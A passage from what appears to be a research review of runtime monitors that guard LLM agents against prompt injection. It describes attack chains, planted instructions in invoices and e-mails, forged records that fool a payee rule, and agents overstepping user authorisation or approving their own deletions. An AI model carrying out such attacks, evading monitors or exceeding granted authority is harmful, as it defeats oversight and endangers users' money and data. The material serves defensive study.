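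The recordings contain tool names such as "send_money" but no categories such as "committing money", so Kekatos and colleagues assigned the categories by keyword. A tool with "delete" in its name counts as destructive, one with "transfer" counts as financial, and one with "confirm" or "approve" counts as an approval. Calls that only read data produce no event.

Some of the recordings come from STAC (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 483 attack chains built to test whether agents notice harm spread over several requests. GPT-4.1 planned sequences of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last had to look harmless on its own. A second component ran each call in a simulated environment and revised the ones that failed. In one chain, the agent compresses a patent application into an archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and then deletes all archives to free up space,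 which destroys the only copy.

In STAC, the attacker types the requests as the user, so the chains are not cases of injected delegation. STAC leaves planted text to future work. The chains also make an approval rule look more useful than it would be in a live system, because an attacker who controls the user's account can approve the deletion.

In chain 395, the agent calls four tools: "search_db", "read", "confirm_for_deletion" and "delete". The first two produce no events. The third produces an approval event and the fourth a destructive action, so MonPoly receives an approval followed by a deletion and raises no alarm. This is a miss, since STAC contains only attacks. The agent made the "approval" call itself, and an agent should not be able to approve its own actions. In chain 0, the only event is an export with no approval before it, and MonPoly raises an alarm.

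The matching is also looser than it appears from the formula, because Kekatos and colleagues dropped the arguments of each call for the general rules. Any approval in a run therefore covers every later risky action in that run. In the invoice case, if the log contained the user's approval of the payment, that approval would also prevent an alarm when the mail agent forwarded the correspondence.

### Detection and false alarms

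MonPoly flagged the harmful last step in 347 of the 483 STAC chains, or 71.8%. Two other monitoring engines flagged the same 347, which confirms that the software applied the rules correctly but doesn't test whether the rules are good. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the 136 misses to last steps outside the five categories, such as changes to a spam filter or a calendar, although a loosely matched approval caused the miss in chain 395. STAC has no honest runs, so it can't be used to measure how often the rules block honest work.

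AgentDojo includes runs with and without attacks, so it provides both rates. Its recordings of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o include 6,680 usable runs with an attack, of which 1,931 succeeded. At least one rule fired in 1,354 of those successful attacks (70.1%). A rule also fired in 36 of the 123 benign runs, which had no injection (29.3%). Because there are so few benign runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. Across AgentDojo's 22 published model configurations without defenses, rules fired in 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and in 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs.

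The results for GPT-4o vary greatly between the four simulated workplaces.

| Suite | Attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 40.1% | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 60.9% | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 19.9% | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 9.3% | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Banking has the highest detection rate because almost everything in it involves money. The rules flag both the attacker's payments and the payments that users asked for. They seldom flag anything in Travel, where payments and exports are rare.

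In this study, a successful attack counts as detected if any rule fired at any point in the run, even if the attack didn't trigger it. For example, if no approval had been recorded for the invoice with the planted paragraph, a rule would fire when the assistant paid the supplier. The run would count as a detected attack, even though the rule fired before the paragraph had any effect and would fire at the same call for the honest invoice.

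In 1,012 of the 1,931 successful attacks (52.4%), a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 342, rules fired only at that call, and in 577 none fired. An early alarm is valuable if the monitor can then stop the attack, but here too, the user's own task may have set off some of these alarms.

There may be an error in the other direction too. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues count 25 benign runs but leave one out of the table's figures because it made no tool calls. That total equals the suite's 16 user tasks plus its 9 injected tasks, which AgentDojo also runs as ordinary requests. The researchers define a benign run as one with no recorded attack or injection, which would include those nine. If they were included, some of the "false" alarms were for payments to the attacker's account that the agent had been told to make. Even so, rules fired in 19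 of the 24 runs, so at least two-thirds of the real user tasks counted must have triggered one.

Keyword matching also caused errors. The word "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched "slack", so inviting a user to Slack counted as an approval and stopped every later rule in the run from firing. Correcting this and a related error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered benign firing from 31.7% to 29.3%. Replacing the keywords with more accurate hand labels for 54 tools raised detection to 79.9%, but it also raised benign firing to 43.9%.

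Some harm can't be detected from the type of action. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe, the rules fired on 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harm in the text itself, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy.

### Why the approval condition did so little

The rules are supposed to separate approved actions from unapproved ones, but the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. In all 6,899 GPT-4o runs, the user sends only one message, at the start, and none of the 68 tools requests approval. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore always true, so the rules fire on every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of keywords would have given the same results.

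Each STAC chain has several user messages, but approvals are still rare. A search of the tool names found approvals in 6 of the 483 chains. A search of the users' messages for words that grant permission found 39, only 3 of which came before the harmful step.

To check whether approvals are simply hard to record, the researchers examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers and must ask before they change anything. In 1,039 of them (52.5%), the customer gave permission before the change. Approval rules could be tested properly on conversations like these, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how often the rules catch them.

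The recordings also lack timestamps, which rules with a time limit need, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test such rules. When consent was valid for 24 hours, for example, MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged one made after 48 hours. These tests show that the rule language can express an expiry date, but they don't measure how often agents act on expired consent.

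The 29.3% is therefore best read as a measure of how often honest tasks involve a risky type of action. In a product where the user can answer questions, the agent would have to stop and ask at least once in roughly that share of tasks.

### Checking where a payee came from

A narrower rule can use information that the recordings do contain. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the honest run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an e-mail. The payee rule flags a transfer only if no earlier account data names the payee:

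$$\square\,\forall p.\;\bigl(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{known payee}(p)\bigr)$$

A similar rule for the Workspace suite flags an e-mail if the recipient has not appeared as a contact in earlier tool results. The table compares each narrow rule with the single general rule it replaces.

| Suite and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any payment | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
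| Banking, unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Workspace, any export | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Workspace, unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

This strikes a better balance than the general rules between catching attacks and letting honest work continue. It also supplies the trusted record that the invoice case needed, although a new supplier's first invoice would still raise an alarm.

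The gain is smaller on more data. Pooled over recordings from many models, the payee rule removed alarms from 75 of 700 benign banking runs, and the recipient rule from 37 of 1,376 benign Workspace runs, reductions of about 11 and 3 percentage points. Adding a condition to an existing rule can only remove alarms, so the size of the reduction is more informative than its direction, although Kekatos and colleagues stress that every change was an improvement and that the result is highly significant. Using both narrow rules within the full set of five reduced the share of benign runs flagged across all suites only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because the other rules still raised alarms.

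*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a related trade-off in database operations when a record changes after an agent reads it and before the agent acts. A guard that refused to act on any record with a new version number blocked 80% of 1,600 cases in which the change was harmless. A guard that checked only the facts relevant to the action blocked none of them. It stopped every unsafe write its rules covered, but let through all five additional hazards that they did not.

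### Falsified history and its repair

An attacker can defeat a rule that relies on an agent's history by writing part of that history. The first version of the payee rule accepted an account number as known if it appeared in text that looked like an account record. Kekatos and colleagues added one such line to each run that the rule had flagged. The line made the attacker's account pass as known in 94.0% of 403 banking runs, and the attacker's address in 99.0% of 203 Workspace runs, which removed the alarm without deceiving any model.

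To fix this, the monitor accepts a payee as known only if the name or number came back in response to a lookup that the agent actually made. A planted line answers no such lookup, so it cannot make a payee count as known. Trusting only tool results would not be enough, because planted text usually arrives inside a tool result. After the change, none of the tested lines removed an alarm, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed exactly the same.

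The weak and repaired versions therefore give identical results on recordings without planted lines, so testing them only on ordinary attacks would not show that the repaired version is safer.

The repair assumes that the attacker can't forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it. It also doesn't establish whether a genuine record deserves trust. The payee rule accepts people who have sent the user money as well as people the user has paid, which is a weak requirement for receiving a large transfer. Kekatos and colleagues suggest also requiring that a trusted contact predate the session, that an approval name the exact payee and amount, and that the user confirm any new payee. They could not test these conditions because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

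### A record that a monitor could use

They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

| Fields | Possible use in a rule |
|---|---|
| Timestamp, session ID | Reject an expired approval or a contact first seen in this session |
| Actor, tool, action | Identify who did what |
| Object, recipient | Tie an approval to one file or payee |
| Source, trust domain | Check where a value came from and whether to rely on it |
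| Approval ID | Match an action to a specific approval |
| State before, state after | Check what the action changed |

Existing benchmarks supply the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. Most of the other fields are easy to record because the harness already has them when the agent calls the tool. But the approval field stays empty if the user never has a chance to approve anything, so the benchmark conversations also have to be redesigned to include one.

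The list lacks two fields relevant to injected delegation, an identifier for the delegation under which an agent acts and a link to the parent delegation. Mishra and Sharad showed that nobody can reliably reconstruct this information afterwards. With the twelve fields alone, a monitor could identify the mail agent as the actor but might be unable to connect its mailbox search to the user's request to pay an invoice.

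### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. If $p$ is the share of runs with an attack, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 1,000 contains a successful attack. In a million runs, a monitor with 70.1% detection flags 701 of the 1,000 attacks. It also flags 29.3% of the 999,000 honest runs, or about 292,700. Only 0.24% of the roughly 293,400 alarms are real, so a reviewer would see more than 400 false alarms for each attack caught.

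The recordings give the opposite impression because they contain far more attacks than benign runs. Among successful attacks and benign runs, 1,354 of 1,390 alarms (97%) were real. Both calculations use the same monitor and differ only in the mix of runs.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suited to selecting runs for human review, not to blocking them. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, even human review would be hard to justify. At that rate, the payee rule, which detects 70.0% of attacks and fires on 24.0% of honest runs, raises the share of alarms that are real only to 0.29%. With 70.1% detection, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.07%, or one in 1,400 honest runs. If one run in ten contained an attack, as might happen for an agent that handles mail from a hostile source, 21% of the general rules' alarms would be real.

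### From calls to runs

Some studies report errors per call, which makes error rates look much smaller. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that sits between the model and its tools. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as hidden database commands, and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in a set its developers assembled, and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 benign calls (1.2%).

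An agent may make many calls in one task, and each is another chance of an error. If errors were independent, the chance that a run of 20 honest calls had at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.012)^{20} \approx 0.21$$

so about 21% of such runs would be interrupted. Six errors are also too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval around 1.2% runs from about 0.6% to 2.6% per call, which becomes roughly 10% to 41% of 20-call runs. In reverse, a monitor that interrupts 29.3% of 20-call runs would need an error rate of only about 1.7% per call. Much of the apparent gap between AEGIS and the general rules could thus come from the unit of counting.

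However, the errors were not independent, because all six came from legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. An agent that never queries a database might run for weeks without a false alarm, while one that writes such queries all day would be stopped constantly. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on the agent's own work instead of relying on an average. Yuan and colleagues suggest an exception for particular tools, which could remove most of these errors for the affected agents.

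The 48 blocked attacks provide little evidence about injected delegation. They come from the categories that the patterns were designed to cover, and a payment to a false account number contains no suspicious text.

### What happens after a block

A replay counts would-be blocks, so the 29.3% doesn't distinguish blocks that would ruin the user's task from those that would only require one click on an approval button.

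*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the same rules to check recordings and to block live calls. It proves that the two verdicts agree on a given sequence of calls if the rule's assumptions about its surroundings hold and every violation becomes certain at some point during the run. A rule that requires approval before a file is deleted meets the second condition, because nothing the agent does later can repair an unapproved deletion. A rule that every refund must eventually have a receipt does not, because the receipt could still arrive until the run ends. However, the proof applies to a fixed sequence of calls, and a live block changes what the agent does next.

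Zheng and colleagues measured one such reaction, using four small models and 1,839 blocked actions that would have been unsafe to repeat. When the notice reported only that the record's version had changed, and included a possibly outdated copy, the agents tried again in 48.2% of cases. When it identified the failed condition and included the current value, they tried again in 1.6%. These blocks followed ordinary data changes, not attacks, but the results show that the wording of a refusal can greatly affect whether an agent tries again. During an attack, however, a detailed notice may reveal protected information of the kind that Chinaei's monitor tries to contain.

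Attackers also adapt. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a defensive prompt telling it to weigh the harms of an action before taking it. On the attacker's first attempt at the harmful step, the success rate fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but it rose back to 86.7% after two more attempts in which the attacker adapted to the agent's replies. Showing the attacker the exact wording of the defence prompts lowered its success rate after three attempts by 7 to 10 percentage points, apparently because it replaced its natural-sounding requests with obvious attempts at evasion.

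## Tests of monitors that enforce permissions and data flow

A test that runs a monitor in front of a working agent can show whether the user's task still gets done, which a replay cannot. Most of the studies below tested monitors this way, with agents that either followed a script or used a live model. With each of these monitors, the model proposes a call, and ordinary code outside the model decides whether the call runs. That code compares fields and sets and never follows instructions written in prose, so planted text cannot instruct it to allow a call. The code can still fail if its rules are wrong or if a call reaches the outside world without passing through it.

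### One call through the monitor

Suppose the operator lets the assistant use the mail agent during invoice tasks, but only to look up earlier messages from the supplier. Acting on the planted paragraph, the mail agent proposes an e-mail to the false audit department. DelegateGuard, the grant-based monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues designed, would run these checks:

1. It identifies the agent making the proposal and looks up that agent's grant. The mail agent cannot use a grant issued to the assistant.
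2. It checks that the declared purpose falls within the grant's purpose. The mail agent can pass this step by declaring "invoice lookup".
3. It checks the operation. The grant covers searching and reading but not sending, so the proposal fails here.
4. It checks the labels on the data. The messages carry a "private mailbox" label, and the agent may move them only if its grant lists that label.
5. It checks the destination. The proposal would fail this step too, because the grant does not include the outside address.
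6. It checks that nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it.

DelegateGuard refuses if any check fails, so the order of the checks affects only the reason it logs. Unlike some of the other monitors, it does not check argument values such as an amount or an account number.

DelegateGuard can only allow or refuse a call. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a monitor that can also have a separate model review a call that no permission covers, and that model may add a permission. A system can also ask the user, but frequent questions tire people. Li, Cao and Xiao cite Anthropic's observation that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts.

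All these designs depend on every call going through the monitor, but EchoLeak needed no tool call to send the data out. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend adding network rules that stop agents from opening outside connections themselves.

### CaMeL and FIDES, the designs of 2025

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, served as models for later monitors. CaMeL uses one model that receives only the user's request and plans the task as a program, and another that processes untrusted content. A custom interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks those records before a tool runs. For example, an invoice can supply an account number to the program but cannot add a step that sends an e-mail. CaMeL's lead author also led the work on AgentDojo. FIDES applies information-flow control, an older technique in which labels on data determine where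 the data may go.

CaMeL now serves as a baseline for newer monitors, whose designers report different results for it. On AgentDojo, Li, Cao and Xiao report no successful attacks against it with any of four models. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 0.3% with one model but 28.1% and 36.1% with two others. Its results are for the most successful group of attacks and for different models, but neither difference fully explains the gap. The two teams may also have configured CaMeL differently.

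They do agree that CaMeL substantially reduces task completion. In the results that both papers report for AgentDojo without attacks, the drop was 16 to 27 percentage points. CaMeL is also slower because it calls a model repeatedly to write its program. Li, Cao and Xiao measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 seconds for an agent with no defence.

The results for FIDES are harder to believe. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, Li, Wang and colleagues found that adding FIDES raised the success rate of attacks on one model from 19.0% to 40.5% and cut task completion from 78.6% to zero. FIDES was probably a poor fit for the benchmark or badly configured. Designers have little reason to tune a competitor's system, so their scores for it are weaker evidence than scores from someone with no system of their own.

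### DelegateGuard: 450 executions

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows: sorting e-mail, scheduling a meeting, summarising a contract, reviewing code and adding a note to a customer record. Each workflow has one legitimate destination for its data. They arranged the agents as a single worker, as a chain of orchestrator, planner and executor, or as an orchestrator whose workers share a memory. The planted text arrived in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent.

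These choices give 45 attacked set-ups, each with an attack-free counterpart. Running all 90 under five treatments makes 450 executions.

| Treatment | Attacked runs that leaked | Honest tasks completed | Honest tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Data labels only | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% | 80% |
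| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Under DelegateGuard, nine runs still leaked, all in code review, where the legitimate destination is a comment that outsiders can read. Code review accounts for nine of the 45 attacked set-ups, so DelegateGuard stopped every leak in the other four workflows but none in code review. This is expected, given the proof that such a monitor cannot protect a public sink it has authorised.

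The 20% thus reflects the choice of workflows. In a test with three more workflows that had public destinations, 36 of 84 attacks got through. When the researchers treated every legitimate destination as internal, none did. An operator can learn more by counting the public destinations its agents may use than by relying on the 20%.

The output monitor failed in the opposite way. It blocks any outgoing message that contains a marked secret, whoever the recipient is. Four of the five workflows must deliver confidential material to someone, as when the contract summary goes to the user, so it blocked all four. Using it only at public destinations, alongside DelegateGuard, should have stopped every leak in this test without blocking an honest task. Tran-Truong and colleagues leave this combination to future work. The combination would do less well outside the test, where secrets carry no marker.

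By this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list of allowed destinations. It did better in ten additional cases, refusing all ten transmissions while the fixed list allowed them. In five, the user cancelled the task before the worker tried to send its result. In the other five, the worker tried to send a type of data it had no permission to move, but to a permitted destination. The fixed list could not catch these cases because it records neither cancellations nor types of data. A company whose agents run long jobs or handle mixed data needs to check for both.

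#### Scripted agents and live models

The agents in the 450 runs followed scripts, so the 100% completion rate shows that the monitor allowed the right calls, but not whether a model would become confused or give up after a refusal. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore ran 90 more with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now dated model, in which agents exchanged free-form messages and could revise their plan once after a refusal. Without the monitor, 38 of the 45 attacked runs would have leaked. With it, nine leaked, all in code review, and the agents completed all 45 honest tasks. In one e-mail attack, the model repeated the forbidden request after the refusal, and the monitor refused it again.

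A smaller test inside LangGraph used four open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Between 11% and 20% of attacked runs leaked, and the agents completed every benign task. The researchers list tests with frontier models as future work. The monitor's decisions don't depend on the model, so stronger models should not weaken them, but those models may be better at finding ways to misuse the permissions they have.

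The monitor also processed 517,401 messages from the public Enron e-mail archive without an error. The large number of messages adds little evidence, because the monitor checks only labels and destinations, not message text, so each message repeated the same two decisions. Each decision took one or two microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

### Runtime Authorization Consistency: no missed blocks in 1,008 workflows

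DelegateGuard compares each call with a grant that stays the same until somebody revokes it. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAC, a monitor under which permissions narrow as the work proceeds. In the paper's example, an assistant has access to a user's calendar, e-mail and messages, and she asks it to find free slots in her calendar. It reads the calendar, searches her e-mail for context, infers a conflict and sends someone a message to reschedule. Ordinary access rules permit every call, but she authorised the assistant only to read her calendar.

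RAC attaches the remaining authority to each step it accepts. For the set of resources, the update is

$$R_{\text{after}} = R_{\text{before}} \cap C$$

where $C$ is the set of resources that the step's result may be used with. Purposes and actions narrow in the same way. After the calendar read, the remaining authority covers working out free slots from that calendar, so RAC blocks the e-mail search. A blocked step leaves no record of acceptance, so the agent cannot use it to justify a later one. The agent's own account of why it needs a call has no effect either, because RAC takes its facts from the software that runs the tools.

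The main test contains 1,248 constructed workflows, 1,008 of which a monitor should block. RAC missed none of these, while the strongest of the simpler monitors, which combined a list of allowed tools with a history of the resources used, missed 509.

This result shows little except that the software works as specified. Zhang, Lee and colleagues derived the correct answers from the same rules that RAC enforces and built the cases to exercise those rules, so any correct implementation would have zero misses. The 509 reflects how many cases depend on something the simpler monitor does not record, such as a change of purpose or an unapproved delegation. If the test had included more cases about forbidden tools, the simpler monitor would have looked better.

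In a second, more informative test, a language model wrote 300 plans without being shown RAC's rules or told what the researchers were looking for. RAC then checked the recorded plans. It blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it reached (92.8%), while the strongest simpler monitor blocked 163 of 237 (68.8%). The totals differ because blocking one step can prevent later ones. Neither monitor blocked any legitimate step it reached. Most of RAC's misses occurred where the recordings did not clearly show a note's source.

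Even this test overstates the monitors' performance, because the researchers kept only decisions whose correct answer followed from explicit facts about the call and excluded hard cases, in which the limits of the user's request are vague. The test also had no attacker. The planning model overreached on its own, so the 92.8% measures how well RAC contains such overreach, not how often it stops injected delegation.

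In a third test, the researchers connected RAC to a real MCP file server and ran 29 prepared steps. RAC stopped nine of them before they reached the server. Five unwanted file changes occurred without RAC but not with it. Across the constructed workflows, 99% of checks took less than 0.4 milliseconds.

RAC requires everything a call relies on to come from a single earlier step, so it blocks an agent from combining two reports into one summary, even if the user authorised both. In the invoice case, the best protection against a false account number is to take the amount from the invoice and the account number from the supplier's verified record, but RAC would block that payment because it draws on two steps. Zhang, Lee and colleagues say that allowing such combinations needs an explicit rule for merging permissions, which they have not yet built.

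### What a permission is tied to

A permission to "send money" gives almost no protection if the attacker can choose the recipient. Four monitors from 2026 tie permissions to narrower conditions: the source of a tool call's argument, the call's effects, the exact change it makes, or the agent's place in a chain of delegation.

#### ToolFence: the source of each argument

In ToolFence, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. For each argument, the list specifies an exact value from the request, specifies a field in the output of a named tool, or lets the agent choose freely. Each permission also limits the number of calls, so an agent with permission for one payment cannot make a second. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list.

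With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero. Task completion without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Completion during attacks rose from 55.2% to 62.1% because the agent more often returned to the user's task. In 85 of AgentDojo's attack cases, the attacker keeps the expected tool and changes only an argument, and ToolFence stopped nearly all of these.

Li, Cao and Xiao removed one component at a time to measure how much each contributed, using Llama 3.3-70B on another benchmark, ASB. Without the checks on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. This is good evidence that controlling which tool the agent calls is not enough.

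ToolFence also did well in a test of 512 labelled proposals, refusing none of the 227 legitimate ones and accepting only five of the 285 unauthorised ones. However, the researchers had added many of the unauthorised proposals specifically to test the budget and the order of steps, so the result is partly a check of the software, like RAC's headline test. All five errors came from one AgentDojo task in which the user's request gives the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. A source check cannot prevent these errors because the number did come from the user.

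In the invoice case, ToolFence would stop the assistant from forwarding correspondence but could let it pay a false account number. The user asked the assistant to pay the invoice, so the request can reasonably be read as permission to pay whichever account the invoice lists.

#### PACE: the effects of a call

PACE makes two checks just before a call runs. The path check traces whether secret or untrusted data could reach a harmful effect through the call. The effect check lists what the call would do, such as sending a given file to a given address, and compares this with the user's request.

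The path check is far too strict by itself. In an experiment that switched the parts on and off, it stopped every AgentDojo attack but cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack, with 64.6% completion. The version that Li, Wang and colleagues evaluated therefore lets the effect check overrule the path check. In the invoice case, the path check would flag any payment whose account number came from the invoice, but the effect check could allow the payment because the user requested it.

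The proofs in the paper apply to a stricter version of PACE that never overrules the path check. The paper acknowledges this difference, but it has no benchmark results for the stricter version, and the version it tested lacks the full guarantee.

Against the most successful group of AgentDojo attacks, PACE reduced the success rate from 100% to 8.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 99.8% to 5.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Task completion fell by less than two percentage points for both models. Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons. It was weakest against InjecAgent-Enhanced, a set of strengthened attacks, 30.8% of which still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna.

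#### Context-to-Execution Integrity: the exact change

A coding agent has to use text written by outsiders, such as bug reports and error logs, to find out what to fix. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a design that lets such text supply only certain values for certain fields. The path of the file that failed can come from a log, once trusted code has confirmed that the path is valid, but the choice of tool and the approval of the change cannot.

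For a code change, his system, CXI, authorises the exact difference between the repository's old and new states. It ties that authorisation to the repository's version, the account making the change and a single-use permission to act. If anything changes after approval, the approval lapses, so an attacker can't get a harmless change approved and then substitute another, or reuse the approval on a different project.

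In 400 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action getting past CXI. The agents completed 231 tasks safely (58%). Of the rest, 73 failed because the software could not interpret the model's output, 61 because CXI did not authorise the proposed change, and 35 because the change ran but did not solve the problem. The totals include no runs without CXI, so they don't show how many of the 169 failures it caused. If all 61 unauthorised changes were legitimate, CXI wrongly blocked 15% of tasks, but it was presumably right to refuse some of them.

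"No unauthorised action" also means that no action broke CXI's own rules, so a harmful change would not count as an escape if the validating code accepted it. Santos-Grueiro states that the quality of that code is a separate question.

#### Bounded Agents: the delegation chain

Muruaga's system carries permissions along the whole chain from the user to the last subagent. A set of permissions has four parts: resources $R$, types of action $A$, classes of data $D$ and forbidden combinations of actions $X$. When one agent delegates to another, software outside the model combines the delegator's permissions with those of the delegate's role:

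$$R_{\text{delegate}} = R_{\text{delegator}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{delegate}} = X_{\text{delegator}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

Actions and data classes combine in the same way as resources, so the delegate gets only what both sets allow and is subject to the prohibitions of both. Each chain also has a budget that limits things like irreversible actions and further handoffs. Whatever the delegator has already used counts against the subagent's budget, so an agent can't reset the budget by delegating. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do never increases from one level of the chain to the next.

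The forbidden combinations can prevent leaks that checks on single calls miss. An agent may have good reason to read private mail and to send messages outside, but doing both in one session can leak the mail. In the invoice case, this rule would stop the mail agent even if it had permission to search and to send. It would also stop an assistant whose user wanted a confidential contract sent to a client, unless the operator made an exception.

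Muruaga's test assumes that the attack has already fooled the model. After the agent's first legitimate call, he inserts the attacker's call himself, so the result does not depend on the model's resistance. In AgentDojo, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the workplace, to zero. When the system also compared each action with a task description written at the start, the success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroy data and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that alter it. The higher remaining rate for altered data fits the design, which leaves other tools to check individual arguments, such as the payee of a payment.

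#### Results side by side

| System | Attack results | Honest work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max: 21.2% to 0% | Completion down 2.0 points; 0 of 227 legitimate proposals refused | 1.63 times the undefended agent |
| PACE | AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna, worst group: 100% to 8.1% | Completion down 1.7 points | None among the main results |
| CXI | 400 coding tasks: no unauthorised action observed | 58% completed; 61 tasks stopped for lack of authorisation | 9 to 15 seconds per AgentDojo request with hosted models |
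| Bounded Agents | AgentDojo data theft: 75–100% to 0% | Completion down 8.6 and 13.9 points in two settings | 0.24 milliseconds per decision at the 99th percentile |

The rows cannot be ranked because the models, the attacks and even the definition of success differ. The times are not comparable either, because Muruaga timed only the decision, whereas the ToolFence figure covers the whole task, including calls to extra models. The delay comes from asking another model to write the rules or review exceptions, since code that compares sets takes almost no time.

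### ControlValve: which agent may call which

Most of these monitors check what an agent does with its tools. ControlValve, a 2025 defence from several of the researchers who fooled AutoGen and Crew AI with false error messages, checks the handoffs between agents. It borrows from control-flow integrity, a technique that keeps a conventional program to the paths its developer intended. Before the agents start, ControlValve generates a graph of which agent may call which and in what order. It then blocks any handoff that is not in the graph and applies a rule about context to each handoff the graph allows.

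The approach works well against the false error message, because a graph with no route from reading a web page to running code blocks the attack however convincing the message is. In the invoice case, a graph with no link between the assistant and the mail agent would stop the attack at the handoff, before any agent searched the mailbox. If other invoice tasks need the mail agent, the link has to exist, and protection then depends on the contextual rule. A graph of handoffs also can't stop a payment to a false account number, because the payment requires no unusual handoff.

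### Controls in products

Developers can't yet rely on their tools to provide these checks by default, as the 2026 audits of agent frameworks showed.

Coding harnesses ship other parts of the design. The sandboxes and central settings in Claude Code and Codex work outside the model, as the monitors' rules do. They limit which files and networks an agent can reach, but they don't check where an instruction came from. Some harnesses use models to review permissions, and planted text can mislead those models. ToolFence and DelegateGuard are research prototypes, so a company that wants argument checks or shrinking grants has to build or adapt them itself.

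### The cost of writing policies

Critics of this approach complain that writing the rules takes expertise and time, and that rules written in advance will obstruct an agent whose job is to work out the next step as it goes.

#### The work and its errors

Santos-Grueiro gives the clearest account of the work of writing policies. The policies for 24 sinks covered 149 fields and needed 141 tests, or about six of each per sink. At that rate, a company with 200 such operations would have to classify about 1,200 fields. His first audit found 18 faults, nine of them serious. The faults included payloads that nobody had marked as able to cause an effect and approvals written in ordinary prose. He corrected them, but a team less familiar with the system would probably make more mistakes.

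He replies that the work exists anyway. Somebody always decides who may receive money or which file an agent may change, even if they decide to leave everything open, and a written policy at least lets others review that decision. Much of the work is also reusable, since the payee field of a payment tool needs protection in every task that uses the tool.

A single error in the grants can undo the protection. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unneeded outside destination, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. Three other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to transmit, blocked every legitimate task. Mistakes that block work are more tolerable because users complain about them immediately, whereas an extra destination causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. The researchers therefore want a user or an organisational rule to confirm every new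 destination.

#### Open-ended tasks

AgentDyn is a useful test of the second complaint because its tasks require agents to change their plans partway through and follow legitimate instructions from third parties. In Li, Wang and colleagues' results, undefended agents completed 63% to 75% of the tasks. CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance, completed none with two of the models and 3.8% with the third. Even if CaMeL was poorly configured, these results strongly support the critics in cases where a plan cannot change.

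PACE completed between 61% and 74% of the same tasks, within three points of the undefended agents. It decides at each call and needs no fixed plan, so rules outside the model don't have to prevent open-ended work. But completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3% on the smaller set of AgentDyn tasks that the researchers used to compare PACE's components. The model was the same but the mix of tasks was different, so an operator whose work resembles the smaller set could see half as many tasks completed.

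ToolFence addresses this complaint by allowing additions to the rules. If the agent needs a call that the original list omitted, the reviewing model can approve it for that task. In the test on ASB, removing this option cut task completion during attacks from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for an agent with no defence. Attack success barely changed, so the added flexibility hardly weakened security in that test. Saving the general form of an approval, without its values, also halved the number of reviews.

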